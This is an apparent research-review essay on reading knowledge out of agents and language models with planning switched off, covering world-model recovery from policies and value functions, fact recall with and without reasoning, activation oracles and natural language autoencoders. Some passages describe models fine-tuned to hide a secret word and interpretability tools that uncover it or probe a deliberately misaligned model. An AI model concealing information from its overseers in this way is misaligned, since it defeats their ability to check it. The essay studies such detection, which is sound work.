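Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) decoded reward instead, in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*. They froze networks trained by self-supervised learning and tested how well a decoder could tell whether a situation brought a reward. Across nine Atari games, the networks that did well on this test also tended to produce better RL agents. They criticise hand-made tests such as the room questions for needing careful design in every new environment and for having no demonstrated link to performance. The lack of a demonstrated link matters when choosing a network for an agent, but much less when the aim is to find out whether a network stores a fact such as a chair's location.

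### Decoding with the planner off

None of these studies disabled a working planner and compared what a decoder could read before and after. A few did read a network while nothing was choosing actions for a purpose. FloWM, the model with the sliding blocks, was given a list of actions. Allchin also fed random sequences to the frozen agents, so that they no longer chose any digits, and trained new decoders on the results. Whether these small agents were in control made little difference to how readable their states were. Of the 106 tasks in which the state had been hard to read, 102 stayed hard, and 10 others became hard.

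Studies of AlphaZero come closer to querying knowledge with planning off, because its tree search is a separate program from its network. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) decoded human chess concepts from the network's layers. The network's first pass over a position is the same whether or not a search follows, so these decoders in effect work with the tree search off. But people already knew these concepts, and a network like this may still look ahead internally, as Leela's does.

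*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a related study of AlphaZero playing the board game Hex, tested both which concepts decoders could read from the program and whether the program could use them. The decoders found useful concepts with high selectivity. During training, AlphaZero learned to use these concepts with search before its policy network could use them alone. The paper also warns that AlphaZero may give little weight to concepts that people can prove and would find useful, which is a drawback for anyone hoping to learn Hex from it.

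The Sokoban agent would be a good subject for the missing experiment, because its planner is inside the network and researchers know roughly where. They could train decoders for the positions of boxes and for the result of a push, erase the path channels that hold the agent's plans, and test the decoders again. A decoder trained on the intact agent might fail only because the erasure had shifted the internal state, so they would also need to train new decoders after the erasure. For comparison, they would need to erase the same number of other channels, since Elazar and colleagues found that removing enough of anything does damage.

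## Can a world model be recovered from a policy or a value function?

An agent that learned only to act may have no separate world model that engineers can run. But the agent's choices and value estimates still depend on how the world works, so engineers can sometimes work backwards from them to a world model. This doesn't require examples with known answers, as training a decoder does.

### Inferring probabilities from choices

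*General agents contain world models*, a DeepMind paper, gives an algorithm that reverses planning by recovering a world model from a policy and a set of goals. It proves that the algorithm works for any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, whatever the agent's design or training.

The proof assumes a world with finitely many states, in which the agent always knows the current state and can get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions, and the probabilities of moving between states stay the same over time. The agent takes a goal as input and never chooses actions at random. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

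The agent can be imperfect, but its failure rate δ limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent on every goal up to depth n. If the best agent could achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 achieves it at least 60% of the time.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and let P̂ be the algorithm's estimate. The theorem guarantees that

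|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

If the true probability is 0.5 and the agent never falls short on goals of depth 51, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. Raising the depth to 201 would halve this limit, and a failure rate of 0.75 at depth 51 would double it. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the true probability is 0.01, the error for the same agent at depth 51 can be up to 0.02, so the estimate could be zero.

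The algorithm works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the lift in the delivery robot's building is free at noon 30% of the time, and an engineer wants to recover this figure from the robot. The engineer gives the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can flash its lamp and then find the lift free at most k times over the next 25 noons, or it can sound its horn and then find it free more than k times. The robot can't influence the lift, so the best it can do is pick the likelier alternative, and its first action shows which one it picked.

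With k = 6, "more than 6" has a 66% chance, so a perfect robot sounds its horn. With k = 7, "at most 7" has a 51% chance, so it flashes its lamp. The switch at 7 gives an estimate of 7/25 = 0.28. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 might still sound its horn at k = 7, where the alternatives are almost equally likely, but it would have to switch at k = 8, which gives 0.32. (Each noon adds two sub-goals, calling the lift and getting the required result, and the opening signal adds one, so 25 noons make a goal of depth 51.)

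The engineer needs only the robot's first action for each value of k, so nobody has to wait 25 days. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole world model. A robot must know about every part of the building to win such bets about all of them, whereas a robot with a single errand may need to know only about the chute that delivers parcels instantly.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that an agent can't avoid learning all this by choosing at random, provided its failure rate is below one half. The limit of one half makes sense because a robot that tossed a coin to choose between the lamp and the horn, and then pursued its choice properly, would do at least half as well as the best possible robot without knowing anything about the lift. Randomness does weaken the guarantee.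 In the example with a probability of 0.5 and depth 51, the largest possible error rises from 0.1 to about 0.18.

### Testing the algorithm

The DeepMind team tested a simpler version of the algorithm, which compares streaks of successes and failures. If an action succeeds with probability 0.8, ten successes in a row (11%) are more likely than two failures in a row (4%) but less likely than one failure (20%). If the agent's choice switches between one failure and two, the algorithm estimates the probability of success at about 0.79.

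The test world had 20 states and 5 actions, and each action in each state had at most five possible results. The agents learned about it from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities:

| Steps of experience | Goals of depth 10 | Goals of depth 50 | Goals of depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
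| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent did as badly as possible on at least some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The algorithm still recovered fairly accurate probabilities from the agents with more experience. Deeper goals improved accuracy only up to a point, probably because the remaining error came from the agents themselves. An agent with 500 steps spread over 100 combinations of state and action had tried each combination only about five times.

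These agents learned an explicit world model from their random steps and planned with it to answer each bet. The algorithm saw only their actions, so the experiment shows that choices can reveal a model, but not that the algorithm works on a neural network that has learned only a policy.

### Why the algorithm needs an agent that pursues goals

The algorithm gets all its information from choices between long-term goals, so it is of little use once planning is off. A robot without its planner cannot compare two unfamiliar bets, so its first action reveals nothing about the lift. A policy might be good enough to choose correctly without planning, but the robot would then still be pursuing goals, which Barnes's proposal was meant to prevent.

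*General agents contain world models* acknowledges that an agent can have a good world model and still fail at its goals because it plans badly. The algorithm may then miss knowledge that a decoder could find. The same applies when the planner is switched off, which is an extreme case of planning badly.

The team proved that the choices of a purely short-sighted agent, one that cares only about the next state, put no limits on any single probability. If such a robot presses the lift button instead of waiting, this shows at most that pressing is at least as likely as waiting to open the doors. The chances could be 90% for pressing and 80% for waiting, or 2% and 1%. Finding out how large a probability is requires goals with several steps.

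An engineer could disconnect the robot's motors and record only its first choices. But the error bound depends on the robot's failure rate, and measuring that rate requires letting the robot pursue goals, at least in a simulation. The paper also gives a version of the theorem that partly avoids this problem by assuming only that the agent acts well according to its own predictions. The algorithm recovers those predictions, whether or not they are true. The agent must still pursue the goals the engineer gives it.

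### Working backwards from value estimates

A value function can reveal a world model without the agent choosing anything. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, start from an agent that has learned to pursue several goals and has a separate set of value estimates for each. For a goal g, Q_g(s, a) is the future reward the agent expects after taking action a in state s. If the estimates are right, they satisfy

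Q_g(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r_g(s′) + γV_g(s′)],

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The bracket is what each next state is worth for goal g, the reward there plus the discounted value of continuing from it.

In Q-learning, a standard RL method, the world's probabilities P are fixed and training adjusts the estimates Q until the two sides of the Bellman equation agree. Letcher and colleagues introduce P-learning, which instead holds the agent's estimates fixed and adjusts P until the two sides agree as closely as possible.

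Suppose the ramp is wet, and a robot that drives up it either reaches the top or slides back to the bottom. The post room is equally far from both places, so each is worth 0.5 for a delivery there. The robot's estimate for driving up the ramp is therefore 0.5 whatever its chance of reaching the top. This is another case of value equivalence, like the red and blue corridors. Now suppose the robot has also learned to deliver to an office near the top of the ramp. For that goal, the top is worth 1, the bottom is worth 0.2, and the robot's estimate for driving up is 0.76. If p is the chance of reaching the top, then p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.2 = 0.76, so p = 0.7.

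The calculation is only as accurate as the value estimates. If the robot's estimate for driving up were 0.74 instead of 0.76, the result would be 0.675. If the top and bottom were worth 0.52 and 0.50, an error of 0.01 would change the result by 0.5. P-learning therefore works best with goals that assign clearly different values to the possible next states.

The number of goals the procedure needs depends on how random the world is. If every action has only one possible result, one goal is enough for almost any reward function, because each state has a different value and the procedure can find the state whose value matches the estimate. If an action can lead to any state, the proof requires as many goals as there are states. Varying the agent's behaviour instead of its goals doesn't generally help. Letcher and colleagues describe worlds with as few as four states in which the values of every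 possible policy for one goal, at every discount rate, do not determine the transition probabilities.

P-learning can work with the planner off. It needs the value estimates, the policy and the reward functions, and calculates which actions the policy would take without carrying them out. But engineers would have to keep the value function, which is one of the parts they would delete to remove the goals from an agent like Dreamer.

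### How many goals were enough

The team tested P-learning on FourRooms, a small maze of 68 squares, in three versions. They extracted a world model from each trained agent, computed new policies using only that model, and then tried them in the real maze. The new tasks were to reach a target while avoiding squares that end the game.

| Version | What happens when the agent moves | Goals in training | Reward of the new policies |
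|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | It goes where it intended | 1 | The best possible |
| Windy | It goes where it intended half the time and veers to one side otherwise | 4 | Within about 1% of the best |
| Teleporting | It goes where it intended, but four squares send it to a random square in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of the best |

The theory guarantees success in the teleporting maze only with 68 goals. Twenty goals may have been enough because most moves were predictable and the procedure required the probabilities to be nonnegative and sum to one.

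Two of these results depended on help from the researchers. In the deterministic maze, they added a random penalty to the reward for each square so that no two squares would have the same value. In the windy maze, they limited the procedure to outcomes where the agent moved to a neighbouring square or stayed where it was, which cut the number of unknowns for each move from 68 to 5. Engineers examining an existing agent may know which outcomes a move can have, but they can't change the rewards the agent learned from.

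Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, is a harder test because the joints can be at any angle and turn at any speed within a range. The agent trained on only four goals, each a position for the arm's fingertip. Its value estimates had an error of 0.57, but the recovered world model had an error of only 0.00012. The model may have been accurate despite the poor value estimates because P-learning mostly checks those estimates against each other, and they were possibly wrong in consistent ways.

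The team then trained policies for three new goals inside the recovered model, without any further experience of the real arm. One was a fingertip position twice as far from the centre as any in training, one was a particular pair of joint angles, and one was a particular turning speed. All three policies came close to the best possible reward. The success on turning speed is the most striking, because no training goal had mentioned speed. To predict when the fingertip would arrive somewhere, the agent had needed to learn how speed changes. (Training new policies in a recovered model is planning again, with the engineers in charge of it.)

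A comparison of 42 network sizes suggests that most of the knowledge in the extracted world models came from the agents rather than the extraction procedure. Agents that earned more reward almost always yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. If the procedure had supplied most of the knowledge, as a large decoder can, weak agents should have yielded good models too.

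In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill. One agent trained on positions and another on speeds, and their recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real physics. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with very different goals can encode nearly the same world model. But the two models also shared most of their errors, which makes the result harder to interpret. The agents may have made the same mistakes, or the recovery procedure may have added them, since it used the same kind of network and the same settings both times.

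### Changing one thing and watching the value

P-learning has much less information to use when an agent has been trained on a single reward function in a complicated world. Researchers can still test what the agent's value function responds to. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) does this in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gets one point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond, and gains or loses 0.1 points when its health changes. It learned from reward alone over 10 billion steps.

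The team froze the agent's networks and recorded 10,000 games. They took states from these games, changed one or two details, and compared the value estimates before and after. For example, only an agent with an iron pickaxe can collect a diamond. If the value function reflects that rule, its estimate should be higher when both the diamond and the pickaxe are present than when one or both are missing.

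| Rule of the game | What the team changed | States tested | Estimates in the expected order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting a diamond takes an iron pickaxe | Diamond and pickaxe | 3,483 | 96% |
| Collecting iron takes a stone pickaxe | Iron and pickaxe | 6,567 | 88% |
| Only ripe plants are edible | Ripeness | 1,883 | 99% |
| Water is most useful to a thirsty agent in poor health | Water, thirst and health | 9,473 | 82% |
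| Cows are most useful to a hungry agent in poor health | Cows, hunger and health | 9,692 | 83% |

Random estimates would pass the diamond and iron tests about a quarter of the time and the plant test half the time, so the value function has learned something about these rules. Running it on an altered state involves no action or planning, so engineers could run the same tests on an agent whose planner was off.

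The results are still narrow. The diamond, iron and plant tests all used states from just before the agent collected the item, so the value function only had to detect that a reward was one step away. It might not encode anything about where diamonds are likely to be. The water and food tests used slightly earlier states, from five steps before the agent drank or ate. The replacements weren't neutral either, since the team replaced diamonds and iron with stone, which the agent can also mine, and an unripe plant may ripen later. All the results come from a single training run.

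The value estimate can also fail to show what the agent knows. The agent has no memory and appears to use its inventory to judge how much reward is left. When the team gave it the inventory from late in a game, the estimate fell for both early and late scenes in 89% of games. A wooden pickaxe lets the agent collect stone, but stone is so common that the pickaxe usually lowers the value, because having one suggests that the agent has already collected most of its rewards. Someone who relied on this test might wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't know what the pickaxe is for.

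The value function was more informative about the agent's motives. In 69% of the games, the agent died by walking into lava. In 72% of these cases, the value estimate was negative just beforehand, and food, water or energy was nearly always low. Lava ends the game without a penalty, whereas a starving agent loses points as its health drains, and points regained later count for less than points lost now. When the researchers trained another agent with a two-point penalty for dying, it did not show this behaviour and did better at the two hardest tasks.

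Because a value function mixes facts with preferences, it is hard to extract knowledge from it. A low estimate can mean that something is unlikely, far away, or unrewarded. Naderi and colleagues could tell these apart only because they knew the rules of Crafter and could predict how each change should affect the reward. Their method can confirm that an agent has learned a known rule, but it is poorly suited to discovering unknown rules.

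### Known goals and known states

The two methods that recover a whole world model also require people to know a good deal in advance, including the agent's goals. The betting algorithm needs an agent that will accept and pursue complicated goals the engineer chooses. P-learning needs the reward function for each goal, which developers usually have for agents they trained themselves. It also needs separate value estimates for actions, which many agents never learn.

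The other requirement, a description of the possible states, makes scaling hard. In a Sokoban level with 40 open squares, four boxes and a player can be arranged in 3,290,040 ways. With four possible moves, the betting algorithm would have to estimate more than 40 trillion probabilities, one for each combination of state, move and next state. Almost all of these are zero, but an engineer can skip them only if they already know which results are impossible.

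With only one goal, P-learning in Sokoban would need value estimates far more precise than the networks in these experiments can produce. One suitable goal could be enough in theory, because Sokoban has no randomness. But if the values of 3,290,040 states all lie between 0 and 1, at least two of them differ by no more than about 0.0000003, and the agent's estimates would have to be more precise than that to tell the two apart. More goals would help, and so would restricting the search to states that one move could plausibly reach, as the team did in the windy maze.

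Computing time is less of an obstacle, at least for small problems. Training an agent for Reacher took up to five minutes on one graphics processor, and extracting its world model took less than ten seconds. Letcher and colleagues haven't tested P-learning on very large environments, and their theory doesn't cover agents that see only part of their surroundings. Cifuentes extends the theory of the betting algorithm to partly visible worlds and also reduces what the agent must be able to do. The original theorem requires competence at every goal up to depth n, and the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially. Cifuentes requires competence only at goals made up of two alternatives, though their number still grows exponentially.

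Neither method can reveal a variable that people left out of the state description. An engineer can recover how often the lift is free at noon only if the state description includes whether the lift is free. P-learning recovered the physics of the Reacher arm after the team had specified that angles and speeds were the quantities that mattered. If the robot had learned that the lift slows down whenever the building's pumps are running, but the state description left out the pumps, the recovered model would show that the lift is sometimes slow without showing why.

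## What do language models still know when they do not reason?

Language models are the largest working example of the kind of agent Byrnes had in mind, now that developers follow self-supervised pretraining on text with a lot of reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning adjusts the same weights that hold the facts, so it doesn't add a separate part that people could turn off.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) shows that RL can teach a model to predict the results of its actions. Researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model act in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household. For each recorded action, such as walking to a side table, the model reasoned about the likely result and described what it would find. RL rewarded descriptions close in meaning to the real outcome. This raised the model's success rate at household tasks from 13.0% to 32.6%,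 without any reward for completing them. RL on the tasks then raised it to 87.9%, compared with 81.0% without the prediction stage. As with the Sokoban agent, deleting everything RL had shaped would therefore delete some knowledge too.

RL also seems to teach language models to plan. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model first gets better at carrying out individual steps, and then its progress depends mainly on strategic planning. Much of this planning takes place in written reasoning (also called chain of thought), the intermediate text a model produces before its answer. For example, a model may try an approach, find that it fails and try another. Written reasoning is the only part of a language model's planning that people can easily switch off.

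### Three ways to switch planning off

"Planning off" can mean three different things for a language model, and each leaves something different running.

| What people do | What this takes away | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Have the model answer at once | Written reasoning | All the weights, including RL's changes, and any planning inside the network |
| Use the base model, the version from before RL | Everything RL added | Ways of reasoning and planning learned from human text |
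| Read internal states without generating an answer | The answer | All processing of the input text |

A base model can still write out its reasoning if the prompt calls for it. It also learned by predicting text written by people who plan, much as Leela's network learned to look ahead by predicting a search's choices.

A model can also look ahead when it answers at once. MindStudio's *Natural Language Autoencoders Explained* describes Claude completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Claude's internal state encodes the rhyme "rabbit" before it writes the word. Researchers at Anthropic had already tested in 2025 whether such a representation affects what a model writes, using the older Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they suppressed the internal pattern for "rabbit" at the end of the first line, the model wrote a second line that led up to "habit" instead. So the model had settled on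 an ending and built the line towards it, with no written reasoning. Planning in the strict sense also requires comparing the lines that different endings would produce, and the experiment doesn't show that the model did this.

Anthropic's later work may suggest a better part of the model to disable. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of the company's interpretability research, summarises a July 2026 paper on a small set of representations that Claude can report on, control and reason with, beneath which a much larger amount of automatic processing takes place. Engineers might one day disable the small set and query the rest, which would be closer to Barnes's proposal than any method in the table. But Claude also uses these representations to report, so disabling them could stop it from answering as well as from planning.

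### Recall with reasoning switched off

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested how many facts models can produce without written reasoning. They asked 13 models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with reasoning on and off, and collected eight answers to every question.

The researchers first checked whether a model had stored each fact. They gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact, typically about 100 words, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question without reasoning. A fact counted as encoded if more than half the answers to either task were right. To count as known, it had to pass a harder test, in which the model had to answer each of four questions correctly more than half the time. Two questions followed the text's order ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two reversed it ("Which band played its first gig at the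 Boardwalk club?").

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of those facts with reasoning off, and 11% to 12% with reasoning on. These failure rates probably overstate how often a model would fail a single question, because a fact counted as unknown if the model failed any one of the four questions.

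Recall without reasoning was weakest for obscure facts and reversed questions. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages but only 63.3% of those from the least visited. Reasoning cut that gap from about 21 points to 12.5. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the original order and 74% when it was reversed. Reasoning cut this gap from 9 points to 2. When the models chose from a list of answers, reversed questions were no harder than the others.

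A larger model doesn't necessarily have better access to what it stores. As Google's Gemma 3 grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts it had not encoded fell from 85% to 23%, while the share it had encoded but couldn't recall without reasoning rose, peaking at 40%.

The encoding test ran with reasoning off, so nearly every fact was available without reasoning, given the right lead-in. But that lead-in was the passage from which the researchers had taken the fact. A person with a real question rarely has such a passage, and none exists for a fact that nobody has written down.

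### Facts a model can recognise but not state

Language models store some facts that they never state, however often people ask. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such facts in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model roughly 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. If the samples didn't include the correct answer from their dataset, they added it.

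They then scored every candidate answer in several ways. Two scores used the probability that the model would generate the answer, and another used the probability that it would call the answer true when asked. The last came from a linear decoder that read the model's internal state after it had processed the question and the candidate. If S is the score, A the set of correct answers and B the set of wrong ones, the model's knowledge of the fact according to that score is

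K = (number of pairs with S(a) > S(b)) / (|A| × |B|),

where each pair consists of an answer a from A and an answer b from B.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. It never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Matching each of the two correct candidates with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. Gemma's probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, its true-or-false judgements in five, and the decoder in all eight.

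On average, the decoder's K was 40% higher, in relative terms, than the K of the best score based on the model's outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 7.2% of questions, the model never gave the correct answer in 1,000 attempts and rated it very unlikely, yet the decoder ranked it above every wrong candidate.

The decoder can recognise a good answer but can't propose one. Letting it choose among the model's own answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, but accuracy reached 32.0% when the list always included the correct answer. The method could help someone who has a short list of possible answers and wants to know which one the model's training supports. It offers much less to someone who has no idea what the answer might be. The usual doubts about decoders apply, although this one couldn't succeed by memorising answers, because it had trained on other facts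 and had to separate several plausible answers to the same question.

### Turning internal states into words

A decoder like this one only scores answers that people supply. Other researchers have trained language models to describe internal states in their own words. The states in question are activations, the lists of numbers a network computes for each token. LatentQA is the task of answering free-form questions about them, and an activation oracle is a model built to do this for any question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles by fine-tuning copies of the models they wanted to examine. A query works like this:

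1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers record an activation v for one or more tokens.
2. The oracle receives a prompt with a question mark as a placeholder for each activation, followed by a question such as "What is this person's favourite food?"
3. Early in the oracle's own processing, the software adds the recorded activation at each placeholder. If h is the oracle's activation there, the new one is h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖, so the addition always has the same length as h.
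4. The oracle answers in words.

The oracles trained on about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions the target model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest the oracle had to predict the words before or after the recorded tokens.

To test recall of stored facts, Karvonen and colleagues invented 100 people, with details such as favourite foods and sports, and trained target models on their biographies. A target then read only "My name is" and one of the names, and an oracle had to give that person's details from the target's activations. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for models without oracle training. The oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The open target models did far better when asked directly, answering over 80% of such questions, perhaps because reading a name doesn't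 make a network retrieve the person's favourite food.

Oracles are more useful for information that a model won't state. In another test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The secret word is an easier kind of fact to find, since fine-tuning had built each model's behaviour around it.

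Oracles also give false answers. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracle was often wrong and gave an answer even when its confidence was low, because they hadn't trained it to express uncertainty. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training questions and supplied activations from several layers. The new oracle scored 84.6% on a test for unsupported details, and the team still describes its false reports as frequent. One simple remedy is to ask the same question ten times and accept an answer only if at least eight replies agree. On the secret words, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases produced an accepted answer.

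An oracle can also succeed through text inversion, which means reconstructing the target's input text and answering from that. This is uninteresting because anyone who read the text could do the same.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method that needs no questions with known answers. One model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in English. Another, the reconstructor, tries to recreate the activation from that description alone. Training pushes the recreated activation towards the original, so the description has to carry information about the original. To keep the descriptions from becoming a code that only the two models can use, the developers first train both models on activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text.

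*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al.) reports that AI agents using these autoencoders did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied the method to the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, and recovered the secret word for most of the models that hid one. Even before a model generated any tokens, the method could reveal what it had been fine-tuned to do.

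Text inversion can't explain all of these successes. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same text to three models with different secret words, and the verbalizer produced three different answers.

Still, a description can be false in ways that the training doesn't catch. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that reconstruction measures how much of the original state the text retains. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a description saying the model believes it is being tested would do equally well on the checks if the activation recorded only that the prompt looked artificial. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that standard training makes descriptions more useful for predicting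 a model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. They instead had the reconstructor model the whole range of activations that fit a description, which kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

### What RL adds to pretraining

If RL only teaches a model when to use what it learned in pretraining, people could go back to the base model without losing knowledge, though that knowledge might be harder to retrieve. Researchers test this by giving the base and RL-trained models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A base model that succeeds 2% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt but has an 87% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100.

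*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) used this measure on several families of models and concluded that the base models already contained all the reasoning paths of the RL-trained models. RL made good paths more likely but sometimes lost others, so the base model could solve a few problems that the trained one couldn't. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes this limit to standard RL reinforcing successful attempts, which means the model learns nothing from problems it never solves. According to the paper, a better choice of training problems can overcome this limit, so the 2025 result may not apply to RL in general.

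Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to build a reasoning model out of a base model. They first sorted the sentences a reasoning model wrote into 5 to 15 types of behaviour, such as checking a result. For each type, they found a pattern that produces the behaviour when added to the base model's activations. The base model then wrote solutions to mathematics problems. Wherever the reasoning model would have written a different token, its internal state determined which pattern to add.

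With reasoning models trained purely by RL, this closed 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models, even though the researchers intervened on only about 5% to 12% of tokens. In the largest pair, the base model solved 69.5% of a set of school-level problems, the combination solved 95.5%, and the reasoning model solved 97.2%. Adding randomly chosen patterns from the same set closed only 20% to 28% of the gap. The base model could evidently perform the individual steps but needed the RL-trained model to choose among them. This fits Byrnes's view that reward teaches a thinker which line of thought to pursue.

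The result may not carry over to leading models. The method closed only 11% of the gap for models that had learned to reason by imitating another model's written work, and about 20% for QwQ-32B, which had learned from both demonstrations and RL. Venhoff and colleagues think imitation teaches new ways of reasoning, but they acknowledge that their patterns may have failed to capture the change. They tested the method only on mathematics.

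More direct evidence that RL improves access to stored knowledge comes from factual recall. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) collected questions that an 8-billion-parameter model failed in three attempts. They applied RL to questions about facts that seemed to be absent from pretraining text, then tested the model on facts that were common there. Accuracy rose from 0% to 10.1%, even though none of the tested facts appeared in the RL training. Supervised training on the same questions raised accuracy to only 0.96%, so lucky guesses explain little of the gain. After RL, the model still failed about 90% of the test questions.

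### Does recall itself take planning?

Reasoning clearly helps models recall facts, but it might do so without any planning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off, mostly on questions about a single fact. Over many attempts, the models gave correct answers with reasoning on that they practically never gave with it off. Reasoning didn't help more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones.

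Part of the benefit comes from computing time alone. The team replaced the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length:

| Question set | Reasoning off | Filler text | Normal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 20.6% | 26.2% | 27.9% |
| EntityQuestions | 45.7% | 55.4% | 56.9% |

Filler text, which can't contain a written plan, provided most of reasoning's gain in accuracy on a single attempt. Real reasoning had a larger lead over filler across many attempts. Repeating "Let me think." helped more than writing it once, so the benefit didn't come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler improved accuracy up to about 2,000 tokens and then began to reduce it.

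Another part of the benefit of reasoning comes from recalling related facts. Gemini gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but got it right when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. The researchers extracted such facts from the written reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning off. This recovered most of the improvement over many attempts. A person could supply related facts, or a fixed routine could ask for them, so this help doesn't require a planner.

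Recalling false facts can also lead a model to wrong answers. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Harder questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the team compared attempts at the same question.

Recall looks most like planning when knowledge is organised in levels. Zhang and colleagues asked models what medical codes stand for, such as 57.95, the replacement of a urinary catheter. Reasoning models often worked down from the chapter to the section to the code, and backed up when they went wrong. On multiple-choice questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8%, while DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same training in reasoning, scored 54.1%. When the prompt told both models to go through the levels before answering,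 V3 rose to 71.7% and R1 only to 79.2%. V3 was still reasoning in that test, because it wrote out its steps, but people had chosen the order of those steps. Someone who knows how a subject is organised can apparently do much of the planning for the model.

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access*, reasoning models recalled more facts after RL on trivia questions. Telling the models to think step by step also helped slightly. This instruction raised GPT-OSS-20B's recall by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of questions, though it didn't help with mathematics.

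The best available estimate of how much recall depends on reasoning comes from Calderon and colleagues, who found that the strongest models they tested could recall 10% to 20% of the facts only with reasoning on. The share that depends on planning is probably smaller, since much of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computing time and a few related facts. But none of these experiments removed planning inside the network, so it may have helped even with the facts that models recalled immediately.

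## What do brain injuries show about knowledge without planning?

Barnes wanted someone to check the guess that lobotomy patients are passive but still fairly intelligent. Byrnes expected these patients to keep their knowledge but lose the ability to solve new problems, and would have been very surprised to hear of one proving a new mathematical theorem. The medical literature supports Byrnes's guess about knowledge fairly well, but the guess about new problems looks too strong, at least for the injuries doctors have studied.

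### What a lobotomy cut

The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz introduced the operation in the mid-1930s. According to *The Legacy of Egas Moniz*, he believed that persistent thoughts dominate the mind in some psychoses, and he hoped to disrupt them by severing the fibres between the frontal lobes and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. He first destroyed the fibres with alcohol and later cut six cores in the white matter (the brain's wiring) on each side. The American doctors Walter Freeman and James Watts then developed the lobotomy. According to *The Evolution of Modern Ablative Surgery*, the surgeon inserted a calibrated instrument blindly and swept it through the tissue by hand.

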